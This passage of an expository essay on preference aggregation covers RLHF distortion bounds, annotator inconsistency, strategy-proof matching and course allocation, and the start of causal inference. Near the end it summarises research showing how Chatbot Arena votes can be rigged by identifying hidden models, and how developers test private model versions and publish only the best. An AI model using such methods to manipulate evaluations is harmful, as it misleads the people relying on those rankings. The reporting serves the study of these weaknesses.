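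### When people want different things

If people differ in what they value, more votes measure the conflict more precisely without resolving it. One common aim is then to maximise average welfare. To connect welfare with comparisons, researchers give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to individuals instead of to the whole population:

P(a person chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(u(x) − u(y)))).

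Here s is the sharpness of choice, often written as β. When one response has utility 1 and the other 0, people choose the better one 73% of the time if s is 1 and 99% of the time if s is 4.6.

Consider two invented populations of 100 people, with s at 4.6.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| First population, 20 people | 1 | 0 |
| First population, 80 people | 0 | 0.109 |
| **First population, average** | **0.200** | **0.087** |
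| Second population, 20 people | 0 | 1 |
| Second population, 80 people | 0.109 | 0 |
| **Second population, average** | **0.087** | **0.200** |

In the first population, the 20 people choose A 99% of the time and the other 80 choose it about 38% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. The second population swaps A and B, so A again wins half. With one comparison per person, even unlimited data couldn't distinguish the two populations. Yet on average A is more than twice as good as B in the first and less than half as good in the second.

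Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns utilities into choice probabilities. A utility gap of 0.109 raises the chance of choosing the better response to about 12 percentage points above one half. A gap nine times as large raises it to 49 points above one half, only about four times as much. Comparisons therefore understate strong preferences. If the curve were a straight line, win rates would give the average difference in utility exactly.

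### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the potential loss with distortion, a concept from voting theory. For each population, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve by the average utility that the trained model achieves. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the achievable average utility.

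Their lower bound extends the example above to many responses. A small minority values one special response highly, while everyone else gets a little utility from each of the others. The groups' sizes make every contest a tie. Since the data contain no clue about which response is special, a rule can only guess. With two responses a guess is right half the time, but with thousands it almost never is. If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below

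D(s) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

NLHF achieves exactly this bound. The proof uses a straight-line limit on the choice curve. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

P(choosing u over v) − 1/2 ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (P(choosing 1 over 0) − 1/2) / s.

On average, NLHF's responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any permitted model, including the one with the highest welfare. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives 0 ≤ W(NLHF)/4 − ℓW(best), where W is average utility. So W(best)/W(NLHF) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(s).

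RLHF without a drift penalty selects the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method is at most D(s)². They also prove that when choices are sharp, its distortion is at least about s, which is twice the distortion of NLHF.

| Sharpness s | Chance of choosing utility 1 over 0 | NLHF, the best possible | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
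| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A limit on drift from the starting model leaves NLHF's guarantee intact but can make RLHF much worse. In an example that fits Gölz and colleagues' construction, with s at 4.6, 95% of people have a utility of 1 for c, 0.2 for a and 0 for b. The other 5% have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the rest. If c makes up 98% of the responses sampled for comparison, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Since b beats c 5.9% of the time and a beats c only 4.8% of the time, b gets a higher score than a, even though a wins 68% of direct comparisons with b.

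This error does no harm if the model can switch to c, which scores highest. But suppose the starting model almost never writes c and splits its answers between a and b. A tight drift limit then prevents the model from writing c often, and RLHF moves it to b, which has an average utility of 0.05, compared with 0.19 for a. NLHF would choose a, because the imagined rival models it compares against are under the same limit and write little except a and b.

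In constructions like this one, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with s. If developers sample the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion can be unbounded. Gölz and colleagues warn that similar problems could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena shows users new and highly ranked models more often than others.

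The exponential example requires a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, examines RLHF with limits on the size of rewards, and its ICML 2026 version focuses on the mismatch. The paper's subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". A developer can check for the mismatch by comparing the two sets of responses.

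### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

A distortion bound covers the worst-case population, and real groups may be far from it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and calculated welfare from held-out ratings. NLHF's mean distortion in the worst-served group was 1.28, so the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more utility. Their method, which can give different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08.

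They also prove why groups with similar tastes do better than the bound. Let W* be the highest average utility that any one distribution over responses can give a group, and let R be the extra utility that members would gain if each got their own favourite. Apart from sampling error, a policy that at least breaks even against every permitted rival among the group's members gives them at least

W* − (D(s) − 1)R.

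If s is 4.6, W* is 0.8 and R is 0.05, the group gets at least 0.73, so the ratio is at most 1.09 instead of 2.34. When nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the drift limit allows, R and the loss are both close to zero.

The ratio also depends on the drift limit. If the model may not change at all, every method has a distortion of exactly 1, however bad the starting model is. Averaging utilities also requires a common scale. Someone has to decide that a utility of 1 means the same for a person who badly needs an answer as for one who merely enjoys it, and that decision can't be made from comparisons alone, however many there are.

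### Whether people have stable preferences

All these results assume that each person has fixed utilities, or at least a consistent ranking. Amos Tversky challenged that assumption in 1969 with five gambles. From one gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00, while the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24. Some participants usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when choosing between the first and the last, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so we can't tell from the experiment how common it is.

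In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that such cycles need not come from inconsistent preferences. Suppose one person's ranking varies from day to day and is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB. Each day's ranking is consistent, yet the person chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. A consistent ranking can contain at most two of these three preferences, so their frequencies can add up to at most 2. Only a higher total would show that some of the underlying preferences were cyclic. The researchers re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found many of the results compatible with consistent but changing rankings.

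A person like this resembles a divided electorate, and a single label records just one of their several rankings. This further weakens guarantees that hold only for single labels, such as the one Xiao and colleagues offer for RLHF.

Other people may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews six decades of research on this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one time to another. In later experiments, some people chose one option over another but rated the other higher, and some responded differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. A separate human study, reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities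 changed which behaviour they preferred.

Label noise affects even the least controversial axiom, Pareto optimality, which requires the reward model to follow unanimous preferences. If five annotators all prefer A but each mislabels a comparison 10% of the time, their labels are unanimous for A only 59% of the time. Five people who have no preference and choose at random will all agree one time in 16, and the axiom then requires the reward model to follow their chance agreement.

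### Audits of annotator consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets where people gave scores from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers used text embeddings to find similar items that the same person had rated, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

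| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

These overall rates should be treated with caution. For PRISM, the paper gives a mean difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If only a fifth of the pairs differ by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 35-point average in the subset that the researchers examined closely. For PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations come from prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness, so a gap between the scores may be correct.

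In PRISM, researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same prompt and response from the same model. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. They classified every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their definitions, which distinguish the two categories partly by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

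PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The two scores in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 observations, and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave a score of 100 to one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other. This is good evidence that wording affects judgments of harm, although it comes from only three pairs.

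The unstable answers in PluriHarms didn't cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

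Both datasets use ratings, while most preference training uses comparisons. Someone whose score for a response changes from 60 to 85 may still prefer it to the same alternative each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than judging an abstract issue, and that labels are probably reliable when one response is clearly better. They expect labels to be least reliable on contested values, where the choice of aggregation rule also matters most.

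Repeating questions won't reveal that annotators interpret a word differently if each applies their own meaning consistently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, although clearer instructions might remove it.

### What richer questions can recover

Asking each person for slightly more information can reveal what single comparisons hide. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study this possibility in linear social choice, where each person has their own weights for a response's features. They prove three results:

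- One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.
- One comparison per person cannot reveal how unequally that utility is spread.
- Two comparisons per person, or one question about whether they strongly prefer a response, can reveal the whole distribution of weights.

The spread of utilities matters to anyone who cares about equality. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but many people would consider the first response fairer.

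The first result is compatible with Gölz and colleagues' proof that single comparisons cannot identify the best response, because the two rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that every person's list of weights has the same overall length, so no one can have stronger preferences than someone else across the board. They also assume that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction in the feature space. In the two invented populations, 20 people cared about nine times as much as the other 80, which the equal-length assumption is designed to exclude. A developer who relies on this result is assuming how strong people's preferences are instead of measuring it.

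The two populations also show that a second answer doesn't always help. Suppose each person answers the same question twice, independently. In both populations, 31% choose A twice and 31% choose B twice, so the data still look identical. A third answer distinguishes them, because 24% choose A all three times in the first population, compared with 19% in the second. In practice people remember their earlier answers, so repeated questions would have to be spaced out or reworded. The proof for two comparisons avoids this difficulty by using many different pairs and the assumed link between them.

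The aggregation rule must also use the extra information from having several comparisons per person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to such data if the rule gives little probability to a response that loses every majority contest. Borda and maximal lotteries both behave this way. To do better, a rule has to use each person's pattern of answers, which is impossible if the dataset doesn't record who gave which label.

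Other kinds of question need their own assumptions. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that asking people to pick the best of three responses can identify nearly everything about a population's utilities, given suitable structure. But if developers fitted Luce's formula to the answers, near-copies among the three responses would cause the vote-splitting described earlier. Asking whether a preference is strong works only if people mean similar things by "strong". Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is, but people can answer slowly because the text is long as well as because the decision is close.

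Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the questions as a cheaper first step. The repeats would show which topics produce stable answers before a developer pays for more elaborate answers. They would not expose an annotator who deliberately misreports a preference every time.

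## Check whether people report their preferences truthfully

A guarantee can fail when people deliberately misreport their preferences, even if the theorem is correct. In the example with five people and three colours, red beats blue by seven Borda points to six. Suppose the three people who rank blue, red, green all report blue, green, red. Red falls to four points and green rises to five, so the group ranking becomes blue, green, red. Green now finishes above red even though all five people prefer red to green, because the Borda rule satisfies Pareto optimality only for the rankings that people submit.

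A strategy-proof rule removes the incentive to misreport preferences. It makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that a truthful report gives each person a result at least as good as any other report would, whatever everyone else does.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the only strategy-proof voting rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. The result assumes that people may hold any ranking, that the rule always picks a single winner, and that at least three alternatives can win.

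Like Arrow's theorem, this result depends on allowing every possible ranking. Suppose five people have single-peaked preferences about the length of an answer, with ideals of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. If the developer uses the average, 310 words, the last person can report 3,250 and move the average to exactly 800. If the developer uses the median, 200 words, that person gains nothing by exaggerating, because their ideal is already above the median and a higher report wouldn't move it. The median is strategy-proof whenever preferences are single-peaked.

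Matching students to schools avoids the theorem in a different way, by assuming that each student cares only about their own place. This assumption rules out most rankings of the possible outcomes.

Strategy-proofness is a property of incentives, so predicting behaviour from it also requires assuming that people recognise the incentive and act on it. Researchers have tested that assumption against decades of evidence from matching markets.

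### How deferred acceptance works

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the deferred acceptance procedure in 1962. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and a full school drops its lowest-priority student if someone with higher priority applies. The process ends when no rejected student has another school to try.

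The following example uses the preferences and priorities from an example in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023). Each school has one place, and West accepts anyone.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's preferences | South | North | West |
| Eli's preferences | North | South | West |
| Farah's preferences | North | South | West |
| North's priorities | Dana | Farah | Eli |
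| South's priorities | Eli | Farah | Dana |

Dana applies to South, while Eli and Farah apply to North. North keeps Farah and rejects Eli, who then applies to South. South keeps Eli and drops Dana, who applies to North. North keeps Dana and drops Farah. Farah applies to South, which rejects her, and then goes to West. Dana ends up at North and Eli at South. This match is stable because no student prefers another school that would take them.

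Honesty is a dominant strategy for the students because a rejection at one school doesn't hurt their chances at others. Eli loses the place at North but still competes for South on equal terms. Under immediate acceptance, the procedure that Boston once used, each round's decisions are final. Dana would get South and Farah would get North in the first round, leaving only West for Eli. Eli could have gotten the place at South instead of Dana by listing it first.

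### How often applicants misreport

Researchers rarely know applicants' true preferences, but some admission systems let people rank the same course with and without funding. Almost everyone should prefer the funded place. Israel's graduate psychology programmes adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014, and the organisers repeatedly told applicants that ranking truthfully was their best strategy. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 672 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funding. In 130 of them, the applicant ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. The scholarships carried no conditions, and nobody else would see the lists.

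Artemov and colleagues collected similar evidence from three countries. The last column is a range because nobody knows where applicants would have ranked the funded place if they had answered truthfully.

| Admissions | Could make the mistake | Made it | Lost a better place because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, universities | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669 to 1,479 |
| Australia, universities | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14 to 201 |
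| Israel, graduate psychology | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3 to 10 |

The Hungarian row comes from a 2020 version of the research. The published version, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023), reports that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of those choices had consequences, costing applicants $6,600 on average. Across the two versions, about 0.7% to 2.1% of applicants lost a waiver.

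Weaker applicants make these mistakes more often. In Israel, applicants whom no programme ranked were more than twice as likely to make one. *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2017), an earlier version of the Hungarian study, found the same pattern for academic ability. But at a given level of ability, applicants from better-off families made more mistakes, so the errors moved waivers from richer to poorer students. The errors also increased university enrolment, because many poorer applicants listed only funded places.

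The same paper used a government reform to test whether tougher competition causes mistakes. In 2012 Hungary sharply cut the number of waivers in business, law and the social sciences but left other fields largely unchanged. The cuts raised the share of final-year school students who made a mistake by 19 percentage points, from a baseline of 6%. Applicants seem to leave out places they don't expect to get, even though listing them is free.

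American medical graduates have used a centralised match since the early 1950s and get plenty of advice about it. Rees-Jones's *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2016) reports a survey of students at 23 medical schools, taken just after they had submitted their lists. While 17% said their list was not their true order of preference, only 5% said they had chosen it strategically. Most of the others in that 17% cited reasons such as family or location, so they may have reported their overall preferences honestly and thought the question meant professional preferences alone.

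Surveys can also understate the problem. In Israel, only 29 of 53 respondents who had made a visible misreport admitted it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) cites an experiment that doesn't rely on self-reports. Medical students who had recently been through the match took part in a paid version with the same algorithm, and 23% submitted untruthful lists.

### Whether the mistakes matter

Artemov and colleagues argue that the outcome can match the theory even when people don't report their preferences truthfully. Farah gets West whether she lists all three schools honestly or lists only West. But the match changes if she doesn't apply to North. Dana and Eli then both get their first choices, and Farah has no place at North even though she has priority over Eli there.

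Artemov and colleagues prove that such chain reactions become unlikely in large markets under certain conditions, including that applicants know their own priority scores. They assume only that applicants avoid mistakes that would substantially worsen their outcome on average. Almost everyone may then misreport their preferences, yet the match approaches the stable one that truthful reports would produce.

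Their result supports using strategy-proofness to predict who gets which place, but not to treat submitted lists as true preferences. The researchers simulated a reform that gave disadvantaged applicants better access, and predicted the new match in several ways. Reusing everyone's old list predicted the wrong place for 40% of applicants, because people had omitted schools that were previously out of reach. Inferring preferences only from the schools that each applicant could have entered reduced the error to 4.5%.

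The field studies are only partly reassuring because they detect only one kind of mistake. An applicant who ranks a safe programme above a favourite appears truthful in their data. The average also doesn't show the cost to applicants who lose a waiver.

### Making honesty obvious

A dominant strategy may be hard to recognise, so Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* proposes a stricter property. Honesty is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of every other strategy. Each comparison covers the outcomes still possible at the first moment when honesty and the other strategy lead to different actions. A person can check this without working through what everyone else might do.

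Suppose people choose prizes in a fixed order. If they choose in person, honesty is obviously dominant, because taking the best remaining prize guarantees it and any other choice gives something worse. If they instead submit rankings in advance and a computer chooses for them in the same order, honesty is still dominant, but not obviously so. Someone who ranks the prizes honestly may get the worst one if they are last in the order, while someone who ranks them dishonestly may get a good one if they are near the front. To see that the difference comes from the order, a person has to compare the honest and dishonest rankings case by case.

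Li tested both versions with groups of four students, who competed for cash prizes whose values everyone could see. An honest list ranked the prizes from largest to smallest, but 29% of the submitted lists used a different order, and 36% of rounds ended differently than they would have with honest lists. When students chose in turn, only about 7% of rounds ended differently than they would have with honest choices. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data from the submitted lists and found that each misreport cost 21 cents on average, while the average profit was 64 cents per round. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest priority score as with the highest. Because the scores were assigned at random, differences in ability can't explain this.

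Li's experiment also compared sealed-bid auctions with auctions in which the price rises until bidders drop out, which make it obvious that honest bidding is the best strategy. People bid more honestly in the rising-price auctions, but a later replication found that differences in the feedback bidders received explained almost all of the improvement, and that the rising price alone had no significant effect.

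*Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) proves that, for general preferences, no procedure that always produces a stable match is obviously strategy-proof for either side. Designers who want stability therefore have to rely on explanation instead. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* found that different explanations changed behaviour little on average, although participants who understood strategy-proofness well nearly always reported their preferences honestly.

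### A guarantee for markets larger than any school

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences despite a theorem about incentives, if the theorem applies only in the limit. Some business schools allocate courses by approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. In the exact version, as *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) explains, every student gets the same amount of "funny money" and declares their preferences. A computer then looks for course prices at which the schedules students would buy fill the available seats.

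Exactly equal budgets can make this impossible. If two students want the last seat in a course more than anything else, either both can afford it or neither can. The approximate version gives students slightly different budgets, chosen at random, and allows small mismatches between seats and demand.

This method is strategy-proof in the large, which means the expected gain from misreporting shrinks to zero as the number of students grows. When there are very many students, each one barely affects the prices, and at fixed prices a student who reports honestly gets the best schedule they can afford.

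In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that the proof guarantees almost nothing about a real school, because it requires many more students than there are possible preferences. With 50 courses and five per schedule, there are 2,118,760 possible schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has more than 12 million digits. Schools simplify the forms, but the number of possible reports still far exceeds the number of students.

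The researchers therefore searched for profitable misreports. They first built an algorithm that took under a minute to find an allocation for a problem that the previous commercial software had not solved in four hours. This let them rerun the allocation for many false reports. They treated a student's actual report as the student's true preferences, raised or lowered the weight of one course at a time, and kept any change that improved the student's expected schedule. The table shows the results for an Ivy League business school with about 500 students, assuming that the student knows everyone else's report but not the random budgets.

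| Method | Students with a profitable misreport | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm, no constraint on envy | 21 | 13.5% |
| New algorithm, standard constraint | 15 | 8.5% |
| New algorithm, stronger constraint | 1 | 0.02% |
| Harvard Business School's procedure | 107 | 23.5% |

When students knew less about each other's reports, the counts for the new algorithm were 20, 11 and 0. At two other business schools, the search found at most one profitable misreport for each version of the new algorithm.

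The algorithm adjusts budgets slightly at the end to match demand to the number of seats. The standard constraint gives students a random rank and forbids adjustments that would make anyone envy a lower-ranked student's schedule. This is enough to make the method strategy-proof in the large, so the guarantee held even though the 15 students could gain by misreporting.

Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computing course. Alice also wants research credits with her supervisor, which are unlimited, and she values them more than the course. If Bob gets the seat and Alice gets only the credits, she doesn't envy him, so the constraint permits this outcome even when she outranks him. If she pretends to value the credits less than the course, she would appear to envy Bob, and the constraint rules out this outcome whenever she outranks him. She risks nothing by lying, because she can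 get the credits either way.

The repair ignores free courses when testing for envy, so Alice now counts as envying Bob if she would prefer some combination of his courses and the free ones to her own schedule. Both constraints satisfy the same axiom for large markets, so the school could not have used the axiom to tell which version was safer. The researchers had worked on the project for more than a year without predicting the manipulation that their search program then found.

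A student could still find a more complicated misreport than the search considered, and three schools are a small sample. Two of the researchers are directors of the company that sells the method. But the search found many profitable misreports in Harvard's procedure, which researchers already knew to be open to manipulation, so its failure to find them under the stronger constraint is informative.

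### What designers learned from the axiom

Strategy-proofness has still been a useful guide to design. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (Rees-Jones and Shorrer, 2023) recounts how the organisers of the American medical match announced a procedure around 1951 that could punish students for ranking a desirable but unlikely hospital highly. After complaints, they switched to a form of deferred acceptance in which hospitals proposed to students. They claimed that students could safely be honest, but theorists later showed that this holds only when students propose. Alvin Roth helped redesign the match on that basis, and the new version started in 1998.

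The new algorithm accommodates special features of the medical market, so it isn't formally strategy-proof. According to simulations that Rees-Jones cites, between zero and nine of the 20,000 or more applicants each year could have gained by misreporting their preferences. The medical match therefore offers almost no opportunity for manipulation, while course allocation offered real opportunities despite having a guarantee that holds in the limit. In both cases, simulations with actual preferences estimated these opportunities better than the axiom did.

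Boston used to assign school places by immediate acceptance, which penalized families for listing popular schools. Only some families understood this, and many children who received no place could have had one if their parents had listed schools more strategically. The city switched to deferred acceptance, under which officials can truthfully advise every family to list schools in order of preference. Rees-Jones and Shorrer consider this simple, trustworthy advice a major advantage even though some people ignore it. In interviews, parents in Denver and New Orleans said they had heard such advice, but few trusted it.

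### The price of strategy-proof preference training

In RLHF, an annotator who cares how the model behaves may have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who each value a response by a weighted sum of its features, as in linear social choice. It shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategy-proof.

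One of their examples has two annotators and two features. The first annotator values only the first feature, and the second annotator values only the second feature. Response A has features (1/2, 1/2), and response B has (3/4, 0). A method that maximises total utility chooses A, which gives each annotator 1/2. If the first annotator labels comparisons as if they disliked the second feature, with weights (1, −1), A's apparent total falls from 1 to 1/2. The method then chooses B, which gives the first annotator 3/4 and the second nothing.

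A strategy-proof method would prevent this, but it can greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Suppose each annotator has a personal favourite worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and one compromise is worth almost 1 to everybody. Training on a single randomly chosen annotator's answers is strategy-proof, but it selects a personal favourite, with an average utility of 1/k. With 100 annotators, that is about a hundredth of what the compromise would give. When annotators largely agree, the same method loses very little.

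The paper's proposed repair relies on the median. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per annotator, the most that an annotator can gain by misreporting is, ignoring logarithms, proportional to

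κ √(d/n),

where κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons.

The guarantee assumes that the model can adjust the average level of each feature independently, which fails if, for example, more detailed answers are always longer. The developer must also know which annotator gave each label. With k annotators, d features and n comparisons per annotator, the bound on lost utility has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). The second part is small only if n is much larger than k²d. Ignoring constants, 100 annotators and 10 features would require far more than 100,000 comparisons from each person.

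The proof also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as annotators are added. This fails in a lopsided population. If 60% of people don't care about a feature and 40% value it highly, the median weight is zero, so the method ignores the feature.

Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that reward honesty, or giving more weight over time to those who prove accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many applications. Their paper is theoretical, so it shows what a strategic annotator could achieve but not how many annotators behave strategically.

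### Who has the motive and the power to misreport

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators want to influence the final model. Paid annotators often have more immediate concerns, such as finishing quickly or giving the answer a reviewer expects. A strategy-proof aggregation rule doesn't remove those incentives, because they come from the terms of employment. Random checks and better pay per task would address them more directly. The assumption is more plausible for a small annotation team, where one person with strong views may supply a noticeable share of the labels.

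Users who rate a chatbot's answers care about its behaviour, but a single rating among millions hardly changes it, so they have little to gain from taking care over a rating, whether to lie or to be honest. Evidence from matching mechanisms suggests that some people will misreport anyway if they misunderstand how their ratings affect the result.

An organised group can have both a motive and enough votes to matter. Strategy-proofness offers little protection here, because its definition covers one person submitting one report. In the example of answer lengths, suppose the person who wants 800 words opens four extra accounts and reports 800 from each. Five of the nine reports are now 800, so the median rises from 200 to 800.

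Public leaderboards attract this kind of manipulation because a high rank is valuable to the company that built the model. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until a user has voted, but Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. They estimated that about a thousand votes could change the rankings substantially. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, Rui Min and colleagues found that a few hundred rigged votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. Neither group measured how often people exploit this vulnerability. Login requirements, limits on votes per account and checks for unusual voting patterns make such attacks harder.

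Companies can also improve their rankings without any false votes. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that some developers had tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 20 points on average.

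## Find the assumptions that data cannot confirm: causal inference

Budish and colleagues could test students' incentives by rerunning a course allocation with false reports. Researchers who want to know what a treatment did to people cannot rerun the past without it, so they need assumptions. Causal inference studies which conclusions those assumptions support. The field has some of the strongest completeness theorems in applied statistics, which prove that a set of rules can derive every conclusion that follows from the assumptions. Comparisons with experiments show that the resulting estimates can still be badly wrong.

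### Observing and intervening

Suppose a school offers tutoring before an exam to its 1,000 students, and 400 accept.

| Earlier grades | Tutored students who passed | Other students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| High | 90 of 100 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| All | 240 of 400 (60%) | 440 of 600 (73%) |

Tutored students passed less often than untutored students overall, but more often among students with the same earlier grades. The overall comparison is misleading because students with low earlier grades were much more likely to accept tutoring.

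A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no loops. Here grades (Z) affect both tutoring (X) and passing (Y), and tutoring affects passing. An intervention, written do(x), sets X to the value x from outside, so it deletes the arrows into X. P(y | x) is the pass rate among students who chose tutoring, while P(y | do(x)) is the pass rate if the school tutored everyone.

The graph also implies that some variables are independent. A path is any route between two variables, whichever way its arrows point. Knowing the value of a variable on a path blocks that path, unless the arrows on both sides point into the variable, as they do for Y in X → Y ← Z. A variable like Y blocks the path until we know its value or the value of something it affects. If knowing a set of variables leaves every path between two others blocked, those two are independent given the set.

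### The rules of do-calculus

Judea Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each letter can stand for a set of variables.

1. **Drop an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete the arrows into X.
2. **Replace an intervention with an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete the arrows into X and out of Z.
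3. **Drop an intervention:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete the arrows into X, and then the arrows into any variable in Z that is not a direct or indirect cause of W.

To find the effect of tutoring, first split the pass rate by earlier grades:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

The second rule turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z), because without the arrow out of X the only path from tutoring to passing runs through grades, which are known. The third rule turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z), since tutoring can't change earlier grades. The result is the adjustment formula:

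P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z).

Since 40% of students have low grades, tutoring everyone would give a pass rate of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%. Tutoring nobody would give 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 64%. Tutoring therefore raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, although the raw comparison suggested a drop of 13.

### What completeness settles

Now suppose the school had not kept the earlier grades. The remaining data, 60% against 73%, fit the world in the table and a world in which grades don't matter and tutoring does harm equally well. Both worlds are compatible with the same graph, so no formula can recover the effect from these data. An effect is identifiable if any two models with the same graph and the same observed data must give the same value for it.

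An effect can sometimes be identified even when a common cause is hidden. If tutoring improved results only by increasing hours of practice, and grades affected practice only through tutoring, recording those hours would let us calculate tutoring's effect without knowing the grades.

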